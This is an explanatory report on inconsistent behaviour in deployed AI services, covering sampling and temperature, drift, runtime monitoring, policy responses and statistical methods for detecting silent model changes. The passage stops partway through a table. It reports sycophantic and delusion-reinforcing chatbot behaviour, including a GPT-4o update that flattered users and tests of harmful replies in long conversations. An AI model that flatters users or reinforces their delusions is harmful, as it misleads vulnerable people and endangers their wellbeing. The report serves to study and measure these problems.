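# How developers reduce inconsistent behaviour in deployed AI services: fine-tuning, live monitoring and release controls

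## What counts as inconsistency in an AI service and what policymakers have asked for

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what should come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their models to the public as services, through a chat window, a phone app or a connection that lets other firms' software send questions and collect answers. A deployed service is the model together with its standing instructions, its settings, the hardware it runs on, and the parts that route and screen requests. When a user asks such a service the same question twice, the answers will often differ in wording and sometimes in substance. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), call AI outputs "typically non-deterministic",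 meaning that the same input can lead to a range of behaviours. Answers also shift with the phrasing of a question, over the length of a conversation and from one month to the next. Officials in the United States and Europe have pressed developers to test and watch their services more closely.

### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a pharmacy chain's website has an assistant that runs on a large developer's model, and a customer asks it, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" It should advise caution because ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and interfere with some of these medicines.

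The pharmacy's software always sends the model more than the customer's question. It starts with a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions (such as keeping answers short and sending people to a pharmacist for anything about doses), and adds the conversation so far. It may also add a document, such as the medicine's leaflet. In many services, all of this then goes to a router, a component that selects which model or setting handles the request. The router may send an easy question to a small, cheap model and a hard one to a larger model. It may also set the reasoning effort, which is how much the model reasons before it answers.

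The chosen model processes the text as tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word. It uses its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, to compute a score for every token that could come next. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the draw. In the usual formula, a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If the only two candidates are "No" with score 2 and "Yes" with score 1, the service picks "No" about 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, it picks "No" almost always. The software then adds the token to the text and the model repeats the computation for the next one, so a different draw early on can change the rest of the answer.

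This arithmetic runs on specialised chips that process many people's requests together. Rounding can differ slightly between chips, or between busy and quiet periods, and these differences can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. One safeguard around the model is a runtime monitor, a system that checks requests, answers or actions while the service is in use. It may stop a request before it reaches the model, or hold back an answer before the customer reads it.

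Each of these parts can change while the assistant keeps its name. The pharmacy can rewrite its system prompt. The developer can set the router to send more requests to cheaper models, swap in newly trained weights, change a default temperature, move traffic to another type of chip, or make a safety filter stricter about medicines. Some changes are accidental. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving software made answers from its Claude models worse for a time.

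Even counting only deliberate changes, AI services change often. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, classified 143 updates from the changelogs of Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI between October 2023 and January 2025. Its summary, *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, reports that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk and 4.8% concentrated on safety and security. The 61.1% figure needs care because it counts new features, stronger capabilities and wider deployment as possible sources of risk, and changelogs include only what developers chose to announce. The ratio of updates to launches is more telling. In 2024 the leading providers released a handful of new foundation models and updated them hundreds of times, while other firms' products were already running on them.

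### Five kinds of inconsistency

People who complain that an AI service is inconsistent may have any of five things in mind. The pharmacy assistant could show all of them:

- Run-to-run variation means different answers to the identical request from an unchanged service. The customer sends the ibuprofen question twice within a minute and gets a caution once and a go-ahead once.
- Rewording sensitivity means different answers to requests that mean the same thing. "Can I take ibuprofen with my tablets?" brings a caution, and "It's fine to take ibuprofen with my tablets, right?" brings agreement.
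- Drift within a conversation is a change in behaviour as the exchange grows longer. In its second reply the assistant sends the customer to a pharmacist; by the sixtieth it is recommending doses itself.
- Drift over time is a change between dates. The caution was there in March and has gone in June, after an update that the pharmacy did not ask for.
- Differences between products or settings arise where several services share one model name. The developer's own app gives the caution and the pharmacy's assistant does not, because it runs with another system prompt and a lower reasoning effort.

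These distinctions matter because fixing one kind of inconsistency can leave the others in place. For example, setting a model's temperature to zero removes most of the randomness from its answers, but does not stop it from agreeing with a customer whose phrasing invites agreement.

Consistency is also different from correctness. An assistant that told every customer, whenever and however they asked, that ibuprofen is safe to take with any other tablet would be consistent but dangerous. Some variation is desirable. Someone who asks twice for ten bakery names wants new ones the second time, and an answer about opening hours should change when the hours do. A service may also have good reason to answer a child and an adult differently. Developers need to control variation in substance that no difference in the facts, the user's needs or the user's wishes can justify. Identifying it takes judgement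 as well as a comparison of texts.

Sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, does not fit neatly into one of these categories. A sycophantic model shows rewording sensitivity if it gives believers and doubters different answers to the same question, but it is consistently wrong if it praises everyone's business plan.

### The two usual remedies

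Developers most often offer fine-tuning and runtime monitoring. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, on chosen examples or with rewards, to change its behaviour. To stop the assistant from agreeing with whatever the customer assumes, the developer might write a few thousand leading questions about medicines, pair each with a sound answer, and train the model on the pairs until it gives that answer however the customer phrases the question. This training is finished before customers use the updated model, so it need not slow the service down. But the same weights produce all the model's answers, so training against one fault can change how it behaves on other questions.

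A runtime monitor checks a model's answers without changing its weights. For example, a small second model might read each draft answer, estimate the chance that it contains unsafe advice on doses, and hold back anything above a threshold. The monitor can catch bad answers of a kind it can recognise, whatever their cause, including a faulty update. But a monitor that looks at one conversation at a time can't detect that an acceptable-looking answer contradicts what another customer got yesterday. It also adds some inconsistency when it blocks harmless answers by mistake, since one customer gets help and the next gets a refusal.

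Policy documents use "monitoring" more loosely. Rao and colleagues use it for any measurement of a system after release, including monthly tests and complaint tallies as well as live filters.

### What policymakers have asked for

The most important texts here are a letter from US state attorneys general, the European Union's AI Act, the NIST report and a White House accord. Only the AI Act is binding law.

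#### The attorneys general's letter

A letter from a coalition of Attorneys General (2025), the officials who enforce consumer-protection law in the American states, comes closest to what ordinary users have complained about. It was sent on 9 December 2025 to thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and Perplexity AI, and companion-chatbot firms such as Character Technologies, Replika and Nomi AI. The coalition had 42 members from states, territories and the District of Columbia, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). They wrote about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", defining sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, and delusional output as anything false or likely to mislead the user, including output in which the software passes for human. They cited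 press reports and court papers that connected chatbots with several deaths, including the suicides of two teenagers.

Many developers fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training pushes the model towards answers they rate highly. The attorneys general also argued that giving too much weight to short-term signals, such as thumbs-up clicks, can cause a model to flatter its users in ways the developer never intended, as an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o had done that spring before the company withdrew it.

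They put sixteen demands to the companies. On testing, they wanted safety tests for sycophantic and delusional outputs before a model reaches the public, and a public commitment to release the results before each rollout. On monitoring, they held that a company remains responsible after release for finding and correcting harmful outputs, and they asked for recall procedures for products that it cannot put right. Their demands on incidents were the most detailed:

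- a public log of incidents and corrective measures
- a published timeline for responses, with 24 hours for high-risk outputs as the example
- publication of the specific changes to training data, fine-tuning and evaluation that follow an incident
- direct notice to users whom harmful outputs may have reached

The attorneys general asked for independent third-party audits of the models, for state and federal regulators to be able to review those audits, and for outside researchers to be free to test systems before release and publish without the company's approval. Some of this wording is nearly identical to a list that Georgetown Law (2025) had published in November. The letter does not include one item from that list, an audit of training data for rewards for agreement or flattery, although that item most directly addresses the cause the attorneys general had described.

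The attorneys general asked the thirteen companies to confirm their commitment to the list by 16 January 2026. The companies were to reply by email to four named officials and offer dates for meetings. The attorneys general did not ask for public replies, and it remains unclear how many companies committed.

A joint letter like this has no legal force, as Gizmodo pointed out, but it puts a warning on record before any lawsuit. The laws behind it are binding, and the attorneys general wrote that companies without adequate safeguards may already be breaking state rules on warnings, defective products and deceptive practices. The law firm Fox Rothschild added that businesses that only use another company's chatbot may also be liable, which would include the pharmacy.

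The letter addresses only some kinds of inconsistency. It applies to assistants that bend to the user's beliefs or slide into a delusion over a long exchange, and its demands for tests before rollouts and published changes apply to drift over time. It does not address variation between runs unless one of the answers is harmful.

#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires consistent performance only from high-risk AI systems. Under Article 15 (official wording in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15*), providers must design these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Providers must also declare the level of accuracy in the instructions for use and make the systems as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies", in particular those that arise from interaction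 with people or other systems.

The scope of Article 15's duty to perform consistently depends on how one reads the words "in those respects". For example, a hiring tool might sort the same 1,000 applications into accept and reject on Monday and Tuesday, getting 90% right each day but making its 100 mistakes on entirely different applicants. Its accuracy would be steady, yet 200 applicants would receive opposite verdicts on the two days. A narrow reading of the duty permits this, though the clause on resilience may not. Article 15 covers drift over time most plainly. It covers sensitivity to rewording and drift within a conversation through the clause on interaction with people, and run-to-run variation only on a more generous reading. The Act sets no numerical limit for any of these and leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in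 the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55, which deals with general-purpose models.

Article 72 also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, so that they can judge whether it still meets the Act's requirements, and to write a plan for this monitoring. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance and a template for these plans.

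The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety legislation already covers, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Annex III includes employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so it does not include the monitoring duty in Article 72, which is in Chapter IX. But the postponed sections define high-risk systems and set the requirements that providers must monitor, so the duty will have little practical effect before December 2027.

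For a general chatbot, the effect is small. A recipe chatbot does not become high-risk because it runs on a powerful model, but a tool that uses the same model to screen job applicants falls under the Act's strictest rules. Makers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025, according to a timeline from FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The Omnibus also made the EU's AI Office the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so one authority will oversee both the model and the system.

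An exemption for older systems matters more for drift. An Annex III system that is on the market before December 2027 comes under the requirements only if its provider substantially modifies it after that date, although Orrick notes that systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For models that change many times a year, the exemption will depend largely on whether a new round of fine-tuning or a new router counts as a substantial modification. On a closely related point, The Future Society has asked for fixed criteria for when a model update requires a new risk assessment, and for standard public documentation of every change.

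#### The monitoring gaps in NIST AI 800-4

Regulators can enforce consistency only if someone can measure it, and the NIST report AI 800-4 mostly documents how unready the field is to do so. The report imposes no duties. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in spring 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Rao and colleagues sorted the results into six categories of monitoring. Functionality monitoring measures whether a system continues to work as intended. Operational monitoring covers steady service across the infrastructure, and human factors monitoring covers transparency and the quality of outputs. The other categories are security, compliance and large-scale impacts on society.

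Drift over time falls under functionality, where the report lists detecting it as an unsolved problem. Faults in chips and serving software fall under operational monitoring, one of the two categories that drew the least attention in the workshops and the literature. The report treats run-to-run variation as an obstacle to monitoring itself, because measurements of a varying system are uncertain. One participant described recording that uncertainty as "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". Such remarks are anonymous and near-verbatim from notes, so they are evidence of what practitioners worry about but not of how often services fail.

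Throughout the report, participants complain that they lack trusted standards. They did not know which tools had been vetted, what exactly to measure, or what to do when a monitor found an anomaly. Poor information sharing makes this worse. In the pharmacy's case, the developer knows when the weights changed and the pharmacy knows what its customers asked, but neither can easily connect the two. Fuller logs would help, but they may contain personal data that the companies cannot lawfully share without consent. Vendors also release new features faster than their customers can work out how to monitor them.

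#### The White House accord

The most recent of the four texts relies on audits. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) describes the four layers of control they agreed to. Each company is to run internal controls on its models' capabilities and alignment, both in training and in deployment. An internal team is to check that the controls are "operating as intended", and an independent external auditor or evaluator is to do the same. An independent committee of the board is to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems found.

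Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though the signatories said it may make sense to turn the measures into law later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

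The pledges gained deadlines on 3 December, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to have held the board committee's meeting. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

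The accord has little to do with the ibuprofen question. Its controls concern cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems, or access them "in unexpected ways", as the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* puts it. Such behaviour is a rare and dangerous kind of inconsistency, and an auditor who looked for it in deployment might well also find drift. But the auditor's task is to check whether a company's controls work as the company intended. If a company has set no target for consistent answers, the auditor has nothing to measure it against, and the NIST workshops found no accepted outside standard to use instead.

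## Measuring inconsistency and detecting silent changes

Even without an agreed standard, anyone who can use a service can measure some of its inconsistency. The simplest test for run-to-run variation is to send the same request many times and count how often two answers disagree. If the pharmacy assistant advises caution on 90% of runs and gives a go-ahead on the other 10%, two runs picked at random will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The tester has to compare what the answers recommend, because two answers that advise caution in different words still agree. Usually people or a second model read each answer and record what it recommends, and their mistakes add some disagreement to the measurement.

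### Repeated runs, rewordings and pass^k

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a rescaled version of this count to test AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They run each task several times, find the share of runs that succeed, p, and compute (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.64 if it succeeds on 90% of runs. They call the average over all tasks outcome consistency. Because constant failure also scores 1, the measure is useful only alongside the success rate. It also comes out too high when there are few runs. With the five runs per task they used, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would average about 0.2 instead of 0.

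For rewording sensitivity, they write five paraphrases of each task's instructions and divide the agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the original, capping the result at 1. An agent that solves fifty of a hundred tasks in the original wording and only the other fifty when they are paraphrased gets a perfect score, even though rewording changed the result of every task. Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025), in *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, compare the answers instead. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure the distance between every pair of answers to differently worded versions of the same question. Their method needs no answer key, so it works for open-ended advice. But the distance also grows with differences in tone, and the embeddings of "you can take it" and "you can't take it" may be close,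 so comparing recorded verdicts is safer for advice about medicines.

For work that has to succeed every time, the usual measure is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. Rabanser and colleagues credit it to the team that built τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, in 2024. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task and its attempts are independent, its pass^8 is 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 43%. If it instead always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half, its average is still 90%, but its pass^8 is about 58%, the average of 100% and 17%. If it always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and never on the tenth, its pass^8 is 90%. A published success rate of 90% is therefore compatible with any pass^8 from 43% to 90%, and a buyer can't tell which without results from repeated runs of each task.

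Developers sometimes report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This metric suits programming, where developers can run tests to find the attempt that works. It is less suitable for a service that answers customers' questions about ibuprofen, because each customer gets only one answer, which may be wrong even when pass@k is high.

### How many questions a test needs

Two samples from an unchanged service will rarely produce exactly the same score. The gap between their scores is the noise floor, and a difference between two versions means little unless it is clearly larger. The direct way to measure the noise floor is to test one version twice, as Kaplan (2026) did in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* before measuring the effects of fine-tuning.

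Rare failures need large samples. Suppose the pharmacy assistant gives unsafe advice on 2% of questions and an update raises this to 3%. On 1,000 test questions, the developer should expect about 20 failures before the update and 30 after it. But the difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of about 7, so a gap of 10 could easily be luck. With the conventional threshold (a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false positive), the developer would miss the rise about 70% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 3,800 independent prompts per version. The approximate formula is:

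n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so the number of prompts needed rises quickly as the change gets smaller. Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.5% takes about 13,800 prompts per version.

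These figures hold only if the prompts are independent, and paraphrases are not, because a model that fails on one wording of a question will often fail on the others. Suppose a developer reaches 3,800 prompts by writing six paraphrases of each question, and failures on paraphrases of the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The set then gives only about as much information as 1,100 independent prompts, and the developer would again miss the rise about two times in three.

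Testing both versions on the same questions reduces the number needed, because differences in difficulty cancel out. About 800 questions are enough in the best case, where every question that failed before fails again and a further 1% start to fail. This is unlikely, because some questions will switch between pass and fail by chance from one run to the next.

Frequent testing produces more false alarms. A check with a 5% false positive rate, run every hour for a year on a service that never changes, will raise about 440 of them. Anyone who monitors continuously needs a much stricter threshold, which makes small changes harder to detect.

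### Errors that recur and errors that vary

A failure rate doesn't show whether the same questions fail each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two possibilities by splitting a model's error into bias, which is the same on every run, and variance, which changes between runs:

error = bias² + variance

They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose two assistants each get 20% of answers wrong, and a tester scores a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The first assistant always fails on the same fifth of the questions, so its variance is zero and its error-incoherence is 0%. The second has a 20% chance of failing on each question. Its squared bias is 0.04 and its variance is 0.16, so its error-incoherence is 80%. A majority vote over several answers would fix most of the second assistant's mistakes but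 none of the first's.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that drew longer reasoning. Hard questions draw longer reasoning, so to control for difficulty, the researchers also split the runs on each question at the median length. The longer runs were considerably more incoherent but about as accurate.

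Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones on easy questions but higher error-incoherence on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. A larger reasoning budget reduced error-incoherence slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers worked better. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in a science test and found that variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias didn't change. Averaging is less useful for an agent that sends emails or issues refunds, because it can't average those actions.

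As models improve, their error-incoherence can rise even while their answers become steadier, because it measures variance as a share of the remaining error. If a model's error falls from 0.40 to 0.10 while its variance falls from 0.10 to 0.05, its error-incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%. The multiple-choice results also combine variation between identical requests with sensitivity to context, because each sample's prompt contained a different set of example questions. Users who repeat an identical request would not see the variance caused by context.

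### Whether more capable agents are more reliable

Rabanser and colleagues studied whether agents had become more reliable as they became more capable. They released the study as a preprint in February 2026, then updated it for a conference. The conference version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Readers had found a mistake in the preprint's calculation of outcome consistency, so its figures for that measure are best ignored.

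Rabanser and colleagues use twelve metrics in four groups. Consistency covers an agent's outcomes, sequence of actions and resource use. Robustness covers reworded instructions, failing tools and changes in data formats. Predictability measures whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results, and safety measures how often it breaks rules and how much harm follows. The overall score averages the first three groups. They report safety separately because an average can hide a rare disaster.

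The researchers ran the agents on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve web browsing and handling files, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after dropping 24 others that contained errors. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only a little, much more slowly than accuracy. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Most coped well with broken tools but did worse when someone reworded their instructions. Calibration, the match between confidence and success, improved noticeably.

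Twenty-six tasks is a small sample, and the researchers used only one agent design per benchmark. They set the temperature to zero where they could, but that setting isn't available for reasoning models, which ran on their providers' defaults. Comparisons between reasoning models and the others therefore include some difference in deliberate randomness.

Consistency can also lag only so far behind accuracy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of runs overall can't have an outcome consistency below 0.64, whereas one that succeeds on half can score anything from 0 to 1. As agents approach perfect accuracy on a type of task, they have to become consistent at it. The gap that Rabanser and colleagues found matters most for tasks that agents sometimes complete and sometimes fail, where a single successful demonstration is most misleading.

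### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

To measure drift, a tester needs either the old version or a record of its answers. In 2023, OpenAI offered dated versions of its models through its API (application programming interface), which other firms' software connects to. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same questions, at a temperature of 0.1.

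The best-known result came from 1,000 questions about whether a number is prime, with prompts that asked the models to work step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Asked about 17077, the March GPT-4 found the number's square root, tested the primes below it and correctly concluded that 17077 was prime. The June version answered "No" and gave no steps. The average length of its answers fell from 638 characters to about 4, and it called 98.7% of the numbers composite (not prime). Half the questions were about primes, so calling nearly every number composite gets about half the answers right.

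The pattern repeated on a second arithmetic task, counting "happy numbers" in a range, where GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% and 67.6% of its final answers changed. These changes are well above random variation. According to Kaplan, versions disagreed with themselves when asked again at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. GPT-4 did improve on some tasks, including questions that require combining several facts.

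The study's prime-number results mostly fit a change in GPT-4's behaviour rather than a loss of capability, although many people took the study as proof that the model had become less intelligent. The March version scored 84.0% when Chen and colleagues asked it to work in steps, but only 59.6% when they didn't. That drop is about three-quarters as large as the fall from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June version may have been able to do the working, but it did not do so when asked. Testing its capability would have required prompts that reliably got it to reason.

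The distinction did little to help businesses with software built on the March version, because their prompts had stopped working. Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-4 had become worse at following many simple formatting instructions. A drop in a benchmark score is good evidence that a service has changed, but weaker evidence about what the model can still do.

### Detecting a change through an API

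Repeating benchmarks is an expensive way to watch for changes. One project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Researchers have since developed cheaper methods that compare a service's output statistically, without checking whether any answer is right.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect answers to the same prompts from a service and a trusted copy of the model. They compare two answers by counting the positions where both have the same token. If answers from the same source are more alike than answers from different sources, the sources probably differ. They repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two groups and recalculate the gap to see how large it could be by chance.

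They first tried the method on models they had altered themselves. They had quantised some, which means storing the weights with less precision to save money, and watermarked others, which means adding a hidden statistical pattern to the text. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. It was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit precision, a mild form of quantisation.

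In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) for four of Meta's Llama models. They flagged 11 as producing different outputs from the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Liang, a co-author, is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and says the company did not see the results before publication.

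An endpoint that differs from the original isn't necessarily worse. On a programming benchmark, the size of the difference was only moderately related to the gap in accuracy. The method also needs a trusted reference. Closed models such as GPT and Claude have no published weights, so an outsider can only compare a reseller with the official service, or the official service with its own earlier behaviour. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test to compare official services with "shadow" APIs, which resell access to well-known models. One reseller's GPT-5 gave measurably different answers from the official model on mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a reseller as faithful, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

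Hourly checks with this method would cost about $146 a year for one endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced that to 14 cents. They send the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and ask for the log probability of each of the most likely tokens, which is the logarithm of the chance the model gave it. These values contain far more information than the token alone. They fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers average them over repeated requests and use a shuffling (permutation) test to check whether the averages have changed.

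The comparison used 290 altered versions of five small open models, some with only one step of fine-tuning. Each method's score is the chance that it gives a changed model a higher reading than an unchanged one, so guessing scores 0.5. Log probability tracking scored 0.915, repeating a short algebra quiz 0.878, and model equality testing 0.670. Model equality testing did badly partly because many of the changes were much smaller than those it was designed to detect. The margins of error for tracking and the quiz overlap, so tracking's clear advantage over the quiz is its lower price. Hourly quizzes would cost $332 a year.

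Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 real endpoints hourly for more than four months. To limit false alarms, they counted a change only if the reading rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and passed a fixed minimum. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and which users might expect to stay fixed. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

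The method's main limit is access to log probabilities. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, return them. Providers can also make the method more expensive, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gets around the access problem by looking for prompts on which a model gives two possible first tokens almost exactly equal scores. At very low temperatures, the output for these prompts is extremely sensitive to small changes in the scores. If the scores start out equal, raising one by 0.01 moves that token's probability from 50% to only 50.25% at temperature 1, but to more than 99.99% at temperature 0.001. A tester can therefore find a few such prompts, record which tokens appear, and check later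 whether one of them has stopped appearing.

Their method needs only ordinary output. In tests on altered models, it scored about 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year, while the best rival that used only output text cost $67 to reach 0.88. They found suitable prompts on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, all fairly cheap. In an earlier trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and identified 8 lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger model.

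These methods are best for detecting that something changed, but they don't show what changed or whether any user would notice. For example, they may detect a single step of fine-tuning that leaves the model's advice on ibuprofen unchanged. They can also miss changes that matter, because a company can rewrite the system prompt in its own app without changing the API that outsiders monitor.

### GPT-5 under one API name

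Finding out whether a change affects people requires testing the behaviour they care about. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how models behave in long conversations with users who show signs of mania or believe in conspiracies. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with 14 opening messages for each of four set-ups. The set-ups were GPT-4o and GPT-5, each used through the API and through ChatGPT. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user. Research assistants copied the messages across by hand for the ChatGPT conversations.

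Two research assistants and a GPT-5 judge graded every reply for four harmful behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four helpful ones (pushing back, calming things down, changing the subject and referring the user to help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

The API tests, which adapted the SpiralBench project's method, were run in early October 2025 and compared with SpiralBench's own results from mid-August. In August, GPT-5 had shown roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, the AI judge found that the model offered under the same API name showed more helpful than harmful behaviour, by a similar factor. The human graders, who scored only the October conversations, put the ratio of helpful to harmful behaviour at about 2.6 to 1.

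A change in the test could also produce a reversal this large. The researchers used GPT-5 as the judge for both sets of results and limited the August data to the same 14 opening messages. The August rubric included a ninth behaviour, claims of consciousness, that wasn't in the October one. The researchers don't report whether the remaining settings, such as temperature, were the same. The best evidence that the reversal came from the model is that GPT-4o's API results were about the same on both dates. A change in the judge or in the simulated user's behaviour would probably have shifted those scores too.

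The API name was gpt-5-chat-latest, which OpenAI's documentation says points to whichever GPT-5 version ChatGPT currently uses, so customers who chose it had agreed to receive updates. The change was an improvement and may well have been deliberate, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in mid-October that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. But a regulator who relied on the August results in October would have got almost every finding the wrong way round, and the API name would not have shown that the model had changed.

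The same study found large differences between the API and ChatGPT. These are the human graders' average scores per turn:

| | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Helpful behaviour | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referrals to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o looked much worse through the API than in ChatGPT, the product people were using. GPT-5 looked slightly better through the API, but that gap could be chance. Its two harmful-behaviour scores are each based on only 14 conversations, and their standard errors, 0.65 and 0.42, are both larger than the difference between the scores. The human graders also agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 on individual behaviours. Kirgis and colleagues can't say what caused the GPT-4o gap. ChatGPT may have had a different system prompt,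 extra safety filters or a different version of the model.

The averages also don't show drift within conversations. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred simulated users to help about equally often overall. GPT-4o's referrals peaked around the fourth turn, then declined as the conversation became more delusional. GPT-5 made few referrals at first and the most near the end, when the user needed them more. A test that stopped after five turns would have wrongly favoured GPT-4o.

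Most researchers use the API because testing the real product is slow. ChatGPT also has a router that can move sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues found no way for outsiders to test the router automatically at scale.

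## Why identical requests get different answers, and deterministic serving

Identical requests can get different answers for two reasons. Operators deliberately use a random draw to pick each token, and the arithmetic that computes the token scores has rounding error. The rounding error remains when an operator turns off the random draw.

### How a service picks each token

The formula that turns scores into probabilities for all the tokens in a model's vocabulary is called softmax:

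pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the tokens, so the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the pharmacy assistant is about to start its answer and has only three candidates:

| First token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
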